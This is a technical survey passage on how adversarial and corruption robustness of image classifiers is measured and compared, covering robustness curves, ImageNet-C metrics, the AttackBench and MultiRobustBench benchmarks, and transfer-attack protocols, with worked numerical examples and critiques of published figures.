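A robust accuracy holds for one norm and one budget, and changing either can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each compute a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and predict the positive class if the score is above zero. Classifier A has weights (3, 4) and classifier B has weights (5, 0). Both give the same correctly classified input a score of 1, so an attacker must lower the score by 1 to cause an error.

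With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker can move both values by ε, which lowers A's score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε and B's by 5ε. With an ℓ1 budget of ε, the attacker does best by changing only the value with the largest weight, which lowers A's score by 4ε and B's by 5ε. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the score falls by ε times the length of the weight vector, which is 5ε for both models. Dividing 1 by the number multiplying ε gives each model's distance to the boundary in that norm.

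| Norm | Distance for A | Distance for B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | A |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Equal |
| ℓ∞ | 0.143 | 0.2 | B |

An evaluator can rank classifiers by robustness only after choosing a norm. For real networks, the ranking can also depend on the size of the perturbation budget and on whether the change is an added pattern, a distortion of shapes or fog.

### Robustness curves

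A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every perturbation budget, so evaluators don't have to choose just one. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed these curves as a replacement for accuracy figures at a single budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plotted two kinds of curve for 15 attacks and 16 models.

The first curve used by Dong and colleagues plots accuracy against the perturbation budget. One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve. For a fixed-budget attack, they run a binary search on each image to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, but not always of FGSM, which takes a full-length step and can step past a narrow region of errors.

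Their second curve plots accuracy against the number of iterations or queries at a fixed perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, ADP, an ensemble whose members are trained to disagree, and a network adversarially trained with PGD both kept 56.0% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255. Under an iterative version of FGSM, ADP fell to 12.2% and the other network only to 48.3%. A flat curve is weaker evidence than a falling one, though. A defence called RSE, which averages predictions over random noise, kept 79.7% accuracy against NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from up to 20,000 queries, but only 23.5% against the white-box iterative attack. Dong and colleagues think the random predictions made the estimated gradients useless.

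The accuracy curves of two defences can cross as the perturbation budget grows. TRADES was more accurate than PGD adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15. This crossing matters little in practice, because 0.15 is about 38/255, nearly five times the standard budget of 8/255. At the standard budget, TRADES was 56.8% accurate under the iterative attack, compared with 48.3% for PGD adversarial training.

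Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found crossings at budgets used in practice. They ran PGD on small CIFAR-10 networks trained with five methods. KW minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. MMR pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, and MMR-UNIV does so in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together. The table gives robust accuracy, which is 100% minus the reported error.

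| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| KW | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| MMR-UNIV | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first among the four defences at a perturbation budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and last, by one point, at 8/255. An author could therefore report accurate numbers and still make it look like the best or worst defence by choosing the budget.

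Testing at a few more budgets helps, but the ranking of two classifiers can still reverse at budgets that weren't tested. Suppose half of one classifier's images lie at distance 0.5ε from the decision boundary and the rest very far away, while all of another's lie at 1.5ε. The second classifier is more accurate at budget ε (100% against 50%), but the first is more accurate at 2ε (50% against 0%). Risse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any two disjoint sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one is more accurate at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second.

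A curve can also reveal a defence that is fitted to the budget used in the test. On MNIST, the curve for MMR with adversarial training bends at about 0.1, the budget used in training. This could mean that training moved the decision boundary only just beyond that distance, which would be enough to score well in a test at 0.1 alone. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget.

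Tang and colleagues reported in 2021 that transformers withstand attacks better than convolutional networks, but Mahmood and colleagues reported no such advantage that year. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attribute the disagreement to the different perturbation budgets in the two studies.

Each curve still measures robustness in only one norm. For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary in any norm is the score divided by a constant, so changing the norm only stretches the curve sideways. But the amount of stretch differs between classifiers, as it does for A and B above, so curves that cross in one norm may not cross in another. Among Risse and colleagues' networks, one trained with MMR for ℓ2 was more robust than MMR-UNIV at 2/255 in ℓ∞ but less robust at 0.1 in ℓ2.

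### Predicting what a longer attack would find

Each point on a curve is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, and long attacks take a lot of computing time. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a short attack can show which models a longer one would break. The "budget" in their title is the number of PGD steps, and ε mostly stays fixed. They tested 42 pretrained image encoders, each with a linear classifier for 100 ImageNet classes, at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.25. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, kept 60.1% of its correctly classified images under 10 steps and 8.4% under 200. DINO ViT-S/16, a transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 points. The longer attack raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

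Their method starts from the margin M, the score of the true class minus the score of its closest rival on the clean image. It also records three falls in that margin:

- L is the largest fall that the gradient at the clean image predicts within ε.
- D₁ is the actual fall after one step of that kind.
- Dₖ is the largest fall that PGD with k steps achieves.

Dividing by L gives three coordinates:

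λ = M / L (slack), κ = (L − D₁) / L (shortfall), ρₖ = (Dₖ − D₁) / L (drift).

The image survives the attack if λ + κ − 1 − ρₖ > 0, or equivalently if M − Dₖ > 0. Suppose M = 3, L = 2, D₁ = 1 and D₁₀ = 2.4. Then λ = 1.5, κ = 0.5 and ρ₁₀ = 0.7, so the left side of the first inequality is 0.3. The image survives ten steps, but it would not survive a longer attack that increased the drift by 0.3.

Adding steps to the attack can change only the drift. A large drift after 10 steps means the attack has already gained a lot by leaving the direction of the first gradient, so it may gain more with further steps. Across the 42 encoders, the median drift at 10 steps had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the accuracy lost between 10 and 200 steps. Accuracy under the 10-step attack had a correlation of −0.006 with that loss. Seventeen encoders lost at least 20 points, including all 11 with the largest drift.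 Only 5 of the 11 encoders with the highest accuracy under the 10-step attack lost that much, about as many as would be expected by chance.

There is less evidence for changes in ε. Huang and colleagues ranked 40 encoders by their drift at one ε and compared the ranking with the share of surviving images that failed at a larger ε. The correlation averaged 0.615 over ten pairs of ε values. The main pool also consists of standard pretrained encoders. In a separate comparison, four robust encoders showed no loss between 10 and 200 steps, so there was nothing for drift to predict. The method can help researchers choose which undefended models to test with a long attack, but it is not yet known whether it can do the same for defences.

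### Average and union accuracy

A model that withstands small ℓ∞ changes may fail when an attacker shifts pixels sideways or alters colours, so many evaluators test several types of attack and then have to combine the results. Suppose a model keeps 60% accuracy under each of two attacks. The average is 60%, but the union accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. It can range from 20%, if the attacks cause errors on entirely different images, to 60%, if they cause errors on the same ones.

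Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, object that the difficulty of the attacks distorts both figures. If no known model does better than guessing against one attack, the union is close to zero for every model and barely distinguishes between them. Their competitiveness ratio therefore compares a model h with a specialist for each attack P:

average ratio = 100 × mean over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

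worst ratio = 100 × minimum over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

Here acc* should be the best accuracy any model could reach against a given attack. Dai and colleagues approximate it with the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained against that attack. If a model scores 30% against one attack, where the ResNet-18 scores 40%, and 45% against another, where the ResNet-18 scores 90%, its ratios are 75% and 50%. The model has more room for improvement against the second attack, even though its accuracy there is higher.

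The benchmark tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on clean images and under nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, colour shifts, two kinds of spatial distortion, two attacks on the JPEG encoding, and changes bounded by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. The highest average ratio of model accuracy to specialist accuracy was 67.76%, and the highest worst-case ratio was 3.30%. No specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, so every model's accuracy fell to 3.3% or less under some attack. A classifier that labelled every image "cat" would be right on 10% of the images under any attack, so its worst-case ratio would be at least 10%, which would put it at the top of the worst-case leaderboard.

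Spatial distortions caused much of the loss in performance. Against elastic attacks, which warp the image smoothly, no model averaged more than 38.48. Extra training data raised the average ratio for networks trained on LPIPS attacks but left the worst ratio about the same. The three models that did best on the worst ratio ranked only fourth to sixth on the average ratio and had the lowest clean accuracy.

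Both ratios depend on the choice of strengths. The ℓ∞ budgets run up to 0.1 in steps of 0.005, so only 6 of the 20 lie within the standard 8/255, and only 4 of the 20 ℓ2 budgets lie within 0.5. The average therefore mostly reflects attacks stronger than those the models trained on. The worst ratio is the lowest ratio for any single attack, rather than a result computed from the worst attack for each image. In the example with two attacks at 60%, it would be the same whether the model classified 60% or 20% of images correctly under both attacks.

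A second metric, the stability constant, is meant to detect sudden drops when an attack differs slightly from those used in training:

stability constant = maximum of |acc(h, P₁) − acc(h, P₂)| / |s(P₁) − s(P₂)|,

where P₁ is an attack the defender trained on, P₂ is any other in the benchmark, and s is the specialist's error, a measure of difficulty. Only pairs whose difficulty differs by at most 3 points count. A low value is good, and Dai and colleagues report values from 1.75 to 5,823.

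Such large values are a reason to be cautious about the metric. Two accuracies can differ by at most 100 points, so a constant of 5,823 requires two attacks whose measured difficulty differs by less than 0.02 points, or about two of the 10,000 test images. Random variation in training the specialists could easily create or remove a gap that small. The lowest value, 1.75, belongs to a model trained on no attacks, for which P₁ can only be the clean images and few pairs qualify. Dai and colleagues advise comparing the constant only between models trained on the same attacks. Their website also plots accuracy against strength for each attack, which is easier to interpret.

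### Natural corruptions

Robustness to fog and sensor noise is naturally measured by an average rather than a minimum, because these corruptions are not chosen to exploit a model's weak points. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 corruptions from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression) to the ImageNet validation images at five severities. Models should not be trained on these corruptions.

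Let E(s, c) be a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Fog hides more than a change of brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

corruption error for c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error (mCE) averages this over the 15 corruptions, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. The relative version measures only the deterioration from clean images:

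relative error for c = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet(clean)].

Mean corruption error (mCE) and relative mCE can disagree. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, much better than AlexNet's, but a relative mCE of 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Suppose fog raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 80%, and a newer model's from 20% to 62%. The newer model's corruption error is 62/80 = 77.5%, but its relative error is 42/40 = 105%. It is still the better choice for foggy images because it makes fewer mistakes on them. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better accuracy in general. Like noise insensitivity, relative error is a perfect zero for a network with a constant output.

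A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, tests stability using short sequences in which an image gradually shifts, tilts or brightens. The flip probability is the share of consecutive frames between which the predicted class changes. Noise has no natural order in time, so noisy frames are compared with the clean first frame instead. When the image changed scale, ResNet-18's predicted class changed between 15.6% of consecutive frames. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mFR is the mean flip rate over the perturbations. The calculation doesn't use labels, so a model can score well by consistently predicting the same wrong class.

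Hendrycks and Dietterich write that for mCE "any baseline will do", including an imaginary one that is always wrong, which turns the score into a plain average. But the choice can change the ranking, because dividing by the baseline's error gives more weight to corruptions that the baseline handles well. Suppose the baseline's error is 80% on snow and 20% on brightness changes. Model A has errors of 60% and 10%, and model B has 40% and 16%. B has the lower plain average, 28% against 35%, but after dividing by the baseline's errors, A has the lower score, 62.5% against 65%.

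Authors vary in what they report. *NoisyMix* (2022), which presents a training method that uses noise, gives plain accuracy and flip probability beside the AlexNet-normalised flip rate. It also repeats the plain figures without the noise corruptions, so readers can check that the gain extends beyond disturbances resembling the training noise. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) averages plain accuracy over 19 corruptions on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version. Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside four of these for validation, so the result is not comparable with an average over the usual 15.

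A high score on ImageNet-C may now reflect familiarity with its corruptions, because, as *LAION-C* (2025) points out, datasets collected from the web already contain blurred and compressed pictures. LAION-C offers six artificial distortions that such datasets should not contain. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, describe other successors to ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C̄ has ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals, ImageNet-3DCC accounts for scene depth, and CCC combines corruptions in pairs whose severity changes over time. In the survey's own tests, larger models gained little robustness for the extra computation.

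### Do adversarial and corruption robustness go together?

Early evidence suggested that defences against attacks might also help with ordinary disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ALP, a defence that attackers had already broken, cut the flip probability by 41% on a smaller version of ImageNet-P. Liu and colleagues later tested 55 ImageNet models against attacks and on seven datasets of unusual images, including ImageNet-C, sketches and odd viewpoints. For a given architecture, adversarial training improved robustness to attack but reduced accuracy on most of these datasets.

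These results are compatible because the metrics measure different things. Adversarial training can make predictions steadier while making more of them wrong. Flip probability measures only how steady the predictions are, whereas corruption accuracy also reflects any accuracy lost on clean images. Dong and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of only 49.0% for an ALP model on ImageNet.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also separates robustness to corruptions from robustness to attacks. As an internal layer of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 was narrowed to a fifth of its full width, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy fell with it. Robustness to attacks was low at every width. A model's score on corruptions may therefore indicate little more than its general accuracy, and it cannot replace a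 test with attacks.

Adversarial training can also make models more robust to corruptions, as in work on adversarial noise that Wang and colleagues cite. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes* reports gains on CIFAR-10-C as well, but it compares adversarially trained models only with one another, so its results don't show whether adversarial training itself helped. The size of the perturbations used in training may matter too. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies spurious correlations, such as a background that accompanies a class in the training data but not in use. Earlier work had found that adversarial training can make models more vulnerable to these correlations, and the paper identifies exceptions when the perturbations are small. Adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift should be tested separately on the same model.

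### A profile or a single score

A profile lists a model's accuracy for each type and size of disturbance. It is long, and comparing two profiles often doesn't show which model is better overall. A single score always ranks the models, but only by fixing how much each condition counts. mCE, for example, weights its 15 corruptions equally. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4%, close to AlexNet's, but its corruption error for JPEG compression is 134%. That figure would be more useful than the mean to a company that processes compressed photographs.

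If the evaluator knows how often each condition occurs, the errors should be averaged with those frequencies as weights. For a camera used in fog one day in ten, fog should get a weight of one tenth. No such frequencies exist for an adversary, and average accuracy can hide a complete failure under one attack, as Carlini objected in the case of DEEPSEC. Average accuracy also rises if the evaluator adds easy attacks to the list. Union accuracy is a better summary for attacks, but it doesn't show which attack caused the errors or how narrowly the others failed, so a developer who wants to repair the model still needs the results for each attack.

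Some benchmarks score attacks by the area under a robustness curve, which averages over perturbation budgets and so doesn't show where two curves cross. Evaluators should choose one score in advance, justify it by the threat model or the conditions of use, and report the full robustness profile alongside it. They should also release the outcome for each image under each attack, because union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every attack, can't be calculated from the separate accuracies.

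## Comparing attacks under equal conditions

A robustness curve depends on the attack as well as the model, so evaluators can also use these curves to compare attacks. Suppose attacks A and B run on the same four images, all of which the model classifies correctly at first. A needs perturbations of size 1, 2, 3 and 4 to cause an error, and B needs 2, 2, 2 and 6. Keeping the smaller perturbation for each image gives 1, 2, 2 and 4.

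| Budget | Success of A | Success of B | Success of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% |

A does better at budgets of 1 and 4, and B does better at 2. A has the lower mean distance (2.5 against 3), but B has the lower median (2 against 2.5). The inventor of either attack could therefore choose a standard measure that ranks their own attack first.

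Cinà and colleagues found that published comparisons also differ in their models, implementations and computation. Many test older attacks in library versions that nobody had checked against the original code, and even versions of the same attack can use different numbers of passes through the model. The code for FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and one library's version of Carlini and Wagner's attack compute the gradients of two class scores separately, which takes two backward passes per iteration when one would be enough. AttackBench removes these differences in five stages.

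### The same models and the same number of passes

The first stage sets which models are attacked. The five CIFAR-10 models are an undefended network, one with a certified defence, two with different forms of adversarial training, and one whose unusual activation function obscures its gradients. Cinà and colleagues included the last to see which attacks cope with gradient masking. The ImageNet models are an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. The attacks run on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

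In the second stage, each attack gets a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A software wrapper between the attack and the model counts the passes for each image. Once they run out, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack finishes running without crashing but makes no further progress. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation found at any point, because many implementations return the last one they tried, which may be larger. None of this requires changing the attack's code.

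For each image, the evaluators search for the smallest perturbation budget at which a fixed-budget attack succeeds, as Dong and colleagues did. In ℓ∞ they start at 1/255 and double the budget after each failure or halve it after each success until the outcome changes. They then narrow the interval by binary search. If an attack fails at 1/255 and 2/255 but succeeds at 4/255, the next run uses 3/255. The evaluators split the 2,000 passes across ten runs, which leaves about 100 gradient steps for each.

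Counting a backward pass the same as a forward pass seems reasonable in practice. In the extended version of their paper, Cinà and colleagues list running times for attacks from AdvLib, one of the six libraries they tested. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, FAB took 270 seconds with 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes per image, and DDN took 260 seconds with 1,000 of each. Running time is a worse basis for comparison because it depends heavily on the code. Two closely related ℓ∞ attacks, PGD from AdvLib and iterative FGSM from Foolbox, made almost the same number of passes, but PGD took 282 seconds and iterative FGSM took 692. AdvLib is the only library that lets each image in a batch have its own budget, which speeds up the search.

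### Scoring an attack against the best known result

The third stage combines all the tested attacks by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any of them found. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which this combined attack fools the model on every image, and let ρ be the model's clean accuracy. An attack's local optimality on that model is

(ρ · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ · ε₀ − area under the combined attack's curve),

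where the curves plot robust accuracy and both areas run from a budget of 0 to ε₀. (The conference version prints ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ, but its text describes clean accuracy.) An attack that matches the combined attack on every image scores 1, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0.

In the four-image example, ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. The area under A's curve is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5, the area under B's is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, and the area under the combined curve is 2.25. Both attacks therefore score

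(4 − 2.5) / (4 − 2.25) = 0.857.

Put more simply, an attack's score is its total shortfall divided by the combined attack's total shortfall. The shortfall on an image is how far the attack's distance is below ε₀, or zero if it isn't below, and the total covers only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. A's total is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, B's is 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6, and the combined attack's is 7, so A and B each score 6/7. A's advantage on the first image cancels B's advantage on the third. B's distance of 6 on the last image adds zero, as would any distance of ε₀ or more.

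Dividing by the combined attack's result makes scores from different models comparable. The fourth stage averages each attack's scores into a global optimality, and the fifth ranks the attacks by this average, separately for each norm and dataset.

An attack's average score can hide its failure on one kind of model. In the extended version's ℓ2 tables, the original FAB code has a local optimality of 96.8%, 84.1%, 96.8% and 93.6% on four CIFAR-10 networks, but 1.4% on a fifth that obscures its gradients. The 74.5% average suggests a fairly good attack, but someone testing a defence that might obscure gradients would need the result for the fifth network.

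### Which attacks came out on top

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from the six libraries and from the inventors' own code. They report 815 experiments, and the AttackBench website repeats the number, but their subtotals add up to 650. All 102 implementations ran on the five CIFAR-10 models, which makes 510 experiments, and 35 ran on the four ImageNet models, which makes 140.

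| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

The percentages measure global optimality. APGD is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the targeted version aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. The other four attacks look for minimum-norm perturbations. APGD compares well with them even though it was designed for a fixed perturbation budget.

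For most norms, the top attacks' scores differ too little to matter, so the choice between them can be based on other factors, such as runtime. On ImageNet in ℓ1, APGD scores 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD takes 1,086 seconds and PDPGD 339. No attack reaches 100% for any norm, so even the best attack is worth combining with others.

Nearly all of the leading attacks set the length of a step independently of the gradient's size, for example by using only the gradient's sign, and the winning attacks all change their step size as they run. Cinà and colleagues infer that these features help. This is plausible, but they compared whole attacks rather than adding or removing one feature at a time.

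Some of the benchmark's authors also have a stake in the ranking. Cinà, Pintor and Biggio helped to develop σ-zero. Rony and Ben Ayed helped to develop DDN and wrote AdvLib, whose versions of attacks do especially well. The code and results are public, so others can check them.

### The same attack in different libraries

On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original APGD code has a global optimality of 90.9%, while the ART library's version has about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to one default setting, the number of starting points: ART starts the attack from five random points and the original from one. The extra restarts use up the passes at the first few budgets, so the search stops before it reaches the smaller budgets.

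The success rate barely shows this. With no limit on the perturbation, ART's version fooled the models on 98.8% of the images and the original on 100%. Such an attack can turn any image into any other, so a success rate well below 100% points to a fault in the code or in how the evaluator applied it. But even a rate close to 100% doesn't mean that the perturbations are close to the smallest possible.

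The five restarts do harm here because they use up limited passes that the search over budgets also needs. An evaluator who tests at a single budget with plenty of computation may well want them.

A second gap, between two versions of APGD on ImageNet, is harder to explain. Cinà and colleagues report that AdvLib's version scores 95.9% in ℓ2 and 97.0% in ℓ∞, while the original scores 36.2% and 39.1%. They note that the original maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib's default loss is based on the difference between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. But they didn't run either version with the other's loss, and the two versions score about the same on CIFAR-10. Their table of leading attacks also lists the two ℓ2 versions as giving similar results on ImageNet, which contradicts their text.

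Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashed when it tried to project a perturbation back into the permitted region, and TorchAttacks' version of DeepFool crashed on images with a certain label. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it. One way to do this is to run the library's version and the original on the same model and images, then compare the distances image by image. An evaluation report should also name the library, its version and every setting, because "APGD" alone could refer to an attack that scores 91% or one that scores 26%.

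### What the ranking depends on

The combined attack is only the best of those tested, so if they all miss the same small perturbations, an attack can score close to 100% and still be far from the true optimum. Adding a new attack can also change the scores of the old ones. Suppose a third attack in the four-image example needs a distance of 2 on the last image and does badly on the other three. The combined distances become 1, 2, 2 and 2, and ε₀ falls from 4 to 2. A now scores 1 and B scores 0, although they were tied before and neither has changed.

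The example is extreme because it has only four images, but ε₀ always depends on the single hardest image. One very hard image raises all the scores. If the original example had a fifth image on which A and B both need a distance of 40, A would score 0.993 and B 0.980. The top scores may be so close together partly because a few images are much harder than the rest.

Some of the scores in the extended version can't have come from the formula. In the ℓ2 tests, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass per image and no backward passes, so it succeeded only on images the models already misclassified. Its local optimality should be zero, but the tables list values between 56.1% and 70.9% on the five CIFAR-10 models. On one of these models it scores 62.4%, while ART's iterative FGSM, which succeeded on 93.2% of the images, scores 0.7%. The software apparently handles failed attacks in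 a way the paper doesn't describe. This should have little effect on the scores of the leading attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image, but the scores of attacks that often fail are unreliable.

AttackBench also runs almost every attack with its default settings. This shows what a library's users get without tuning, but an attack with poor defaults may do much better if tuned. Because AttackBench searches over budgets, APGD has to divide its 2,000 passes among ten runs, whereas at a single budget of 8/255 it could use them all on one run of 1,000 steps. An evaluator who needs robust accuracy at one budget should compare success rates at that budget, with the same number of passes for each attack, rather than rely on optimality.

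The benchmark covers only untargeted gradient attacks on image classifiers. Its models and images are also public, so someone could tune an attack to them or even hard-code the answers. Cinà and colleagues suggest checking for this with a hidden test set.

### Attacks made on one model and tried on another

An attacker who can't query the target model can still perturb images to fool a different model, called the source (or surrogate), and hope that they also fool the target. These transfer attacks make no passes through the target, so a fair comparison must use the same sources, targets and amount of computation on the source for each attack.

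Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the source, with seven other networks and five defences as targets. Several attacks did worse than MI-FGSM, an older method that they were supposed to improve on. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to iterative FGSM, had an average success rate of 38.3%, compared with 36.3% for AI-FGTM, 32.3% for VA-I-FGSM and 31.4% for I-FGS²M.

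An attack that fools the source model more often may transfer less well to other models. Iterative FGSM fooled the source, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the images, compared with 49.2% for one-step FGSM, but it averaged only 21.7% on the twelve targets, compared with 28.7% for the one-step attack. The published averages, 27.7% and 30.3%, make this gap look smaller because they include success on the source, which an average meant to measure transfer should exclude.

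Another problem is that the formula counts an image as a success even if the model misclassified it before the attack. Against an adversarially trained target, iterative FGSM had a success rate of 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%, and most of the other gradient-based attacks were within a few points of these. Against VGG-16, the rates ranged from 36.5% to nearly 90%. The adversarially trained model probably misclassified close to 40% of the images before any attack, in which case some attacks had hardly any effect on it.

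Wang, Ge and colleagues gave every untargeted attack ten iterations, but this doesn't equalise computation because some attacks need more passes through the model per iteration, which is why AttackBench counts passes. MI-FGSM computes one gradient per iteration. VMI-FGSM, which averaged 52.7%, also computes gradients at a sample of nearby points, and part of its lead may come from these extra passes. A fair comparison would give MI-FGSM the same number of passes and use them as effectively as possible, for example by averaging gradients over several slightly altered copies of the image.

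### Changing the budget and the source

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) shows how strongly the conclusion can depend on the protocol. The study used 500 images that all the compared models classified correctly before the attack, so existing errors were not counted as attack successes. The table gives the average attack success on ordinary, undefended target models, excluding the source model. OPS, an attack designed for transfer, transforms the image before computing each gradient.

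| Attack | Source | Budget | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 6.2% |
| PGD | Adversarially trained Swin-B | 16/255 | 78.5% |
| OPS | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 71.9% |
| OPS | Ordinary ConvNeXt-B | 16/255 | 95.5% |
| PGD | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 2.8% |
| OPS | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 14.3% |

At 16/255, OPS looks more than ten times as good as PGD when both use an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source. But plain PGD using an adversarially trained Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, does better than OPS using the ResNet-50. At 4/255, none of the seven attacks made on ResNet-50 averages more than 14.3%.

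The 78.5% and 14.3% success rates come from different attacks, sources and budgets, so the budget alone doesn't explain the difference. For OPS with the same source, cutting the budget from 16/255 to 4/255 lowers the success rate from 71.9% to 14.3%. For PGD at the same budget, changing the source raises the rate from 6.2% to 78.5%. The second comparison is slightly uneven because, when the adversarially trained Swin-B is the source, the targets include an ordinary Swin-B, on which the attack succeeded 95.6% of the time. Without that target, the average falls from 78.5% to 72.8%.

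Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that high success at 16/255 may come from damage to the image rather than from a weakness the models share. They therefore prefer 4/255 for untargeted attacks. They also recommend targeted attacks at 16/255, since general damage is unlikely to push several models towards the same chosen label. In that targeted test, OPS has an average success rate of 11.7%, and none of the other six attacks exceeds 1.6%.

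Their own results cast some doubt on the first argument. PGD perturbations made on ResNet-50 also change pixels by up to 16/255, but they fool the other models only 6.2% of the time. So changes of that size aren't enough by themselves, and the pattern matters. A simple control would be to add random noise of the same size, or to swap the perturbations between images, and count the errors that remain. If few do, the attack has found something specific to the image that several models respond to.

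There are other reasons to test at smaller budgets. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a paper on a new transfer attack, reports that recent work has moved from 16/255 to 8/255 and even 4/255 because 16/255 has become relatively easy for strong attacks. Defences have long used 8/255, so attack results at that budget are easier to compare with results for defences.

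### Choosing the source model

A source with the same architecture as the target does not necessarily give the attacker the best chance. At 4/255, PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of the images, and examples made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one on 5.6%. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) had already found that a source with the target's architecture and training procedure is not the worst case for the defender, and that relying on one gives misleading estimates of robustness. In tests on commercial cloud services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found no architecture that was consistently the best source.

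Even the random numbers used in training affect whether an adversarial example transfers. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compared two source models with the same architecture, training data and algorithm but different random weights. With identical attack settings, the two sources gave the same result, transfer or no transfer, in about 80% of cases. A small difference between two attacks on one source may therefore disappear if the evaluator retrains the source, so a fair comparison needs several sources.

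When targets differ in robustness, Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide an attack's transfer success rate by its success rate when run directly on the target. This is meant to separate poor transfer from a target that is hard to fool, but it favours attacks that are weak in the white-box setting. For example, PGD examples made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fool an adversarially trained ViT-B on 8.4% of images, and OPS examples fool it on 9.0%. PGD succeeds on 42.0% of images when run directly on the ViT-B, and OPS on only 17.4%. The ratio is therefore 0.20 for PGD and 0.52 for OPS, so OPS appears to transfer more than twice as well, although it fools the ViT-B on only three more images out of 500.

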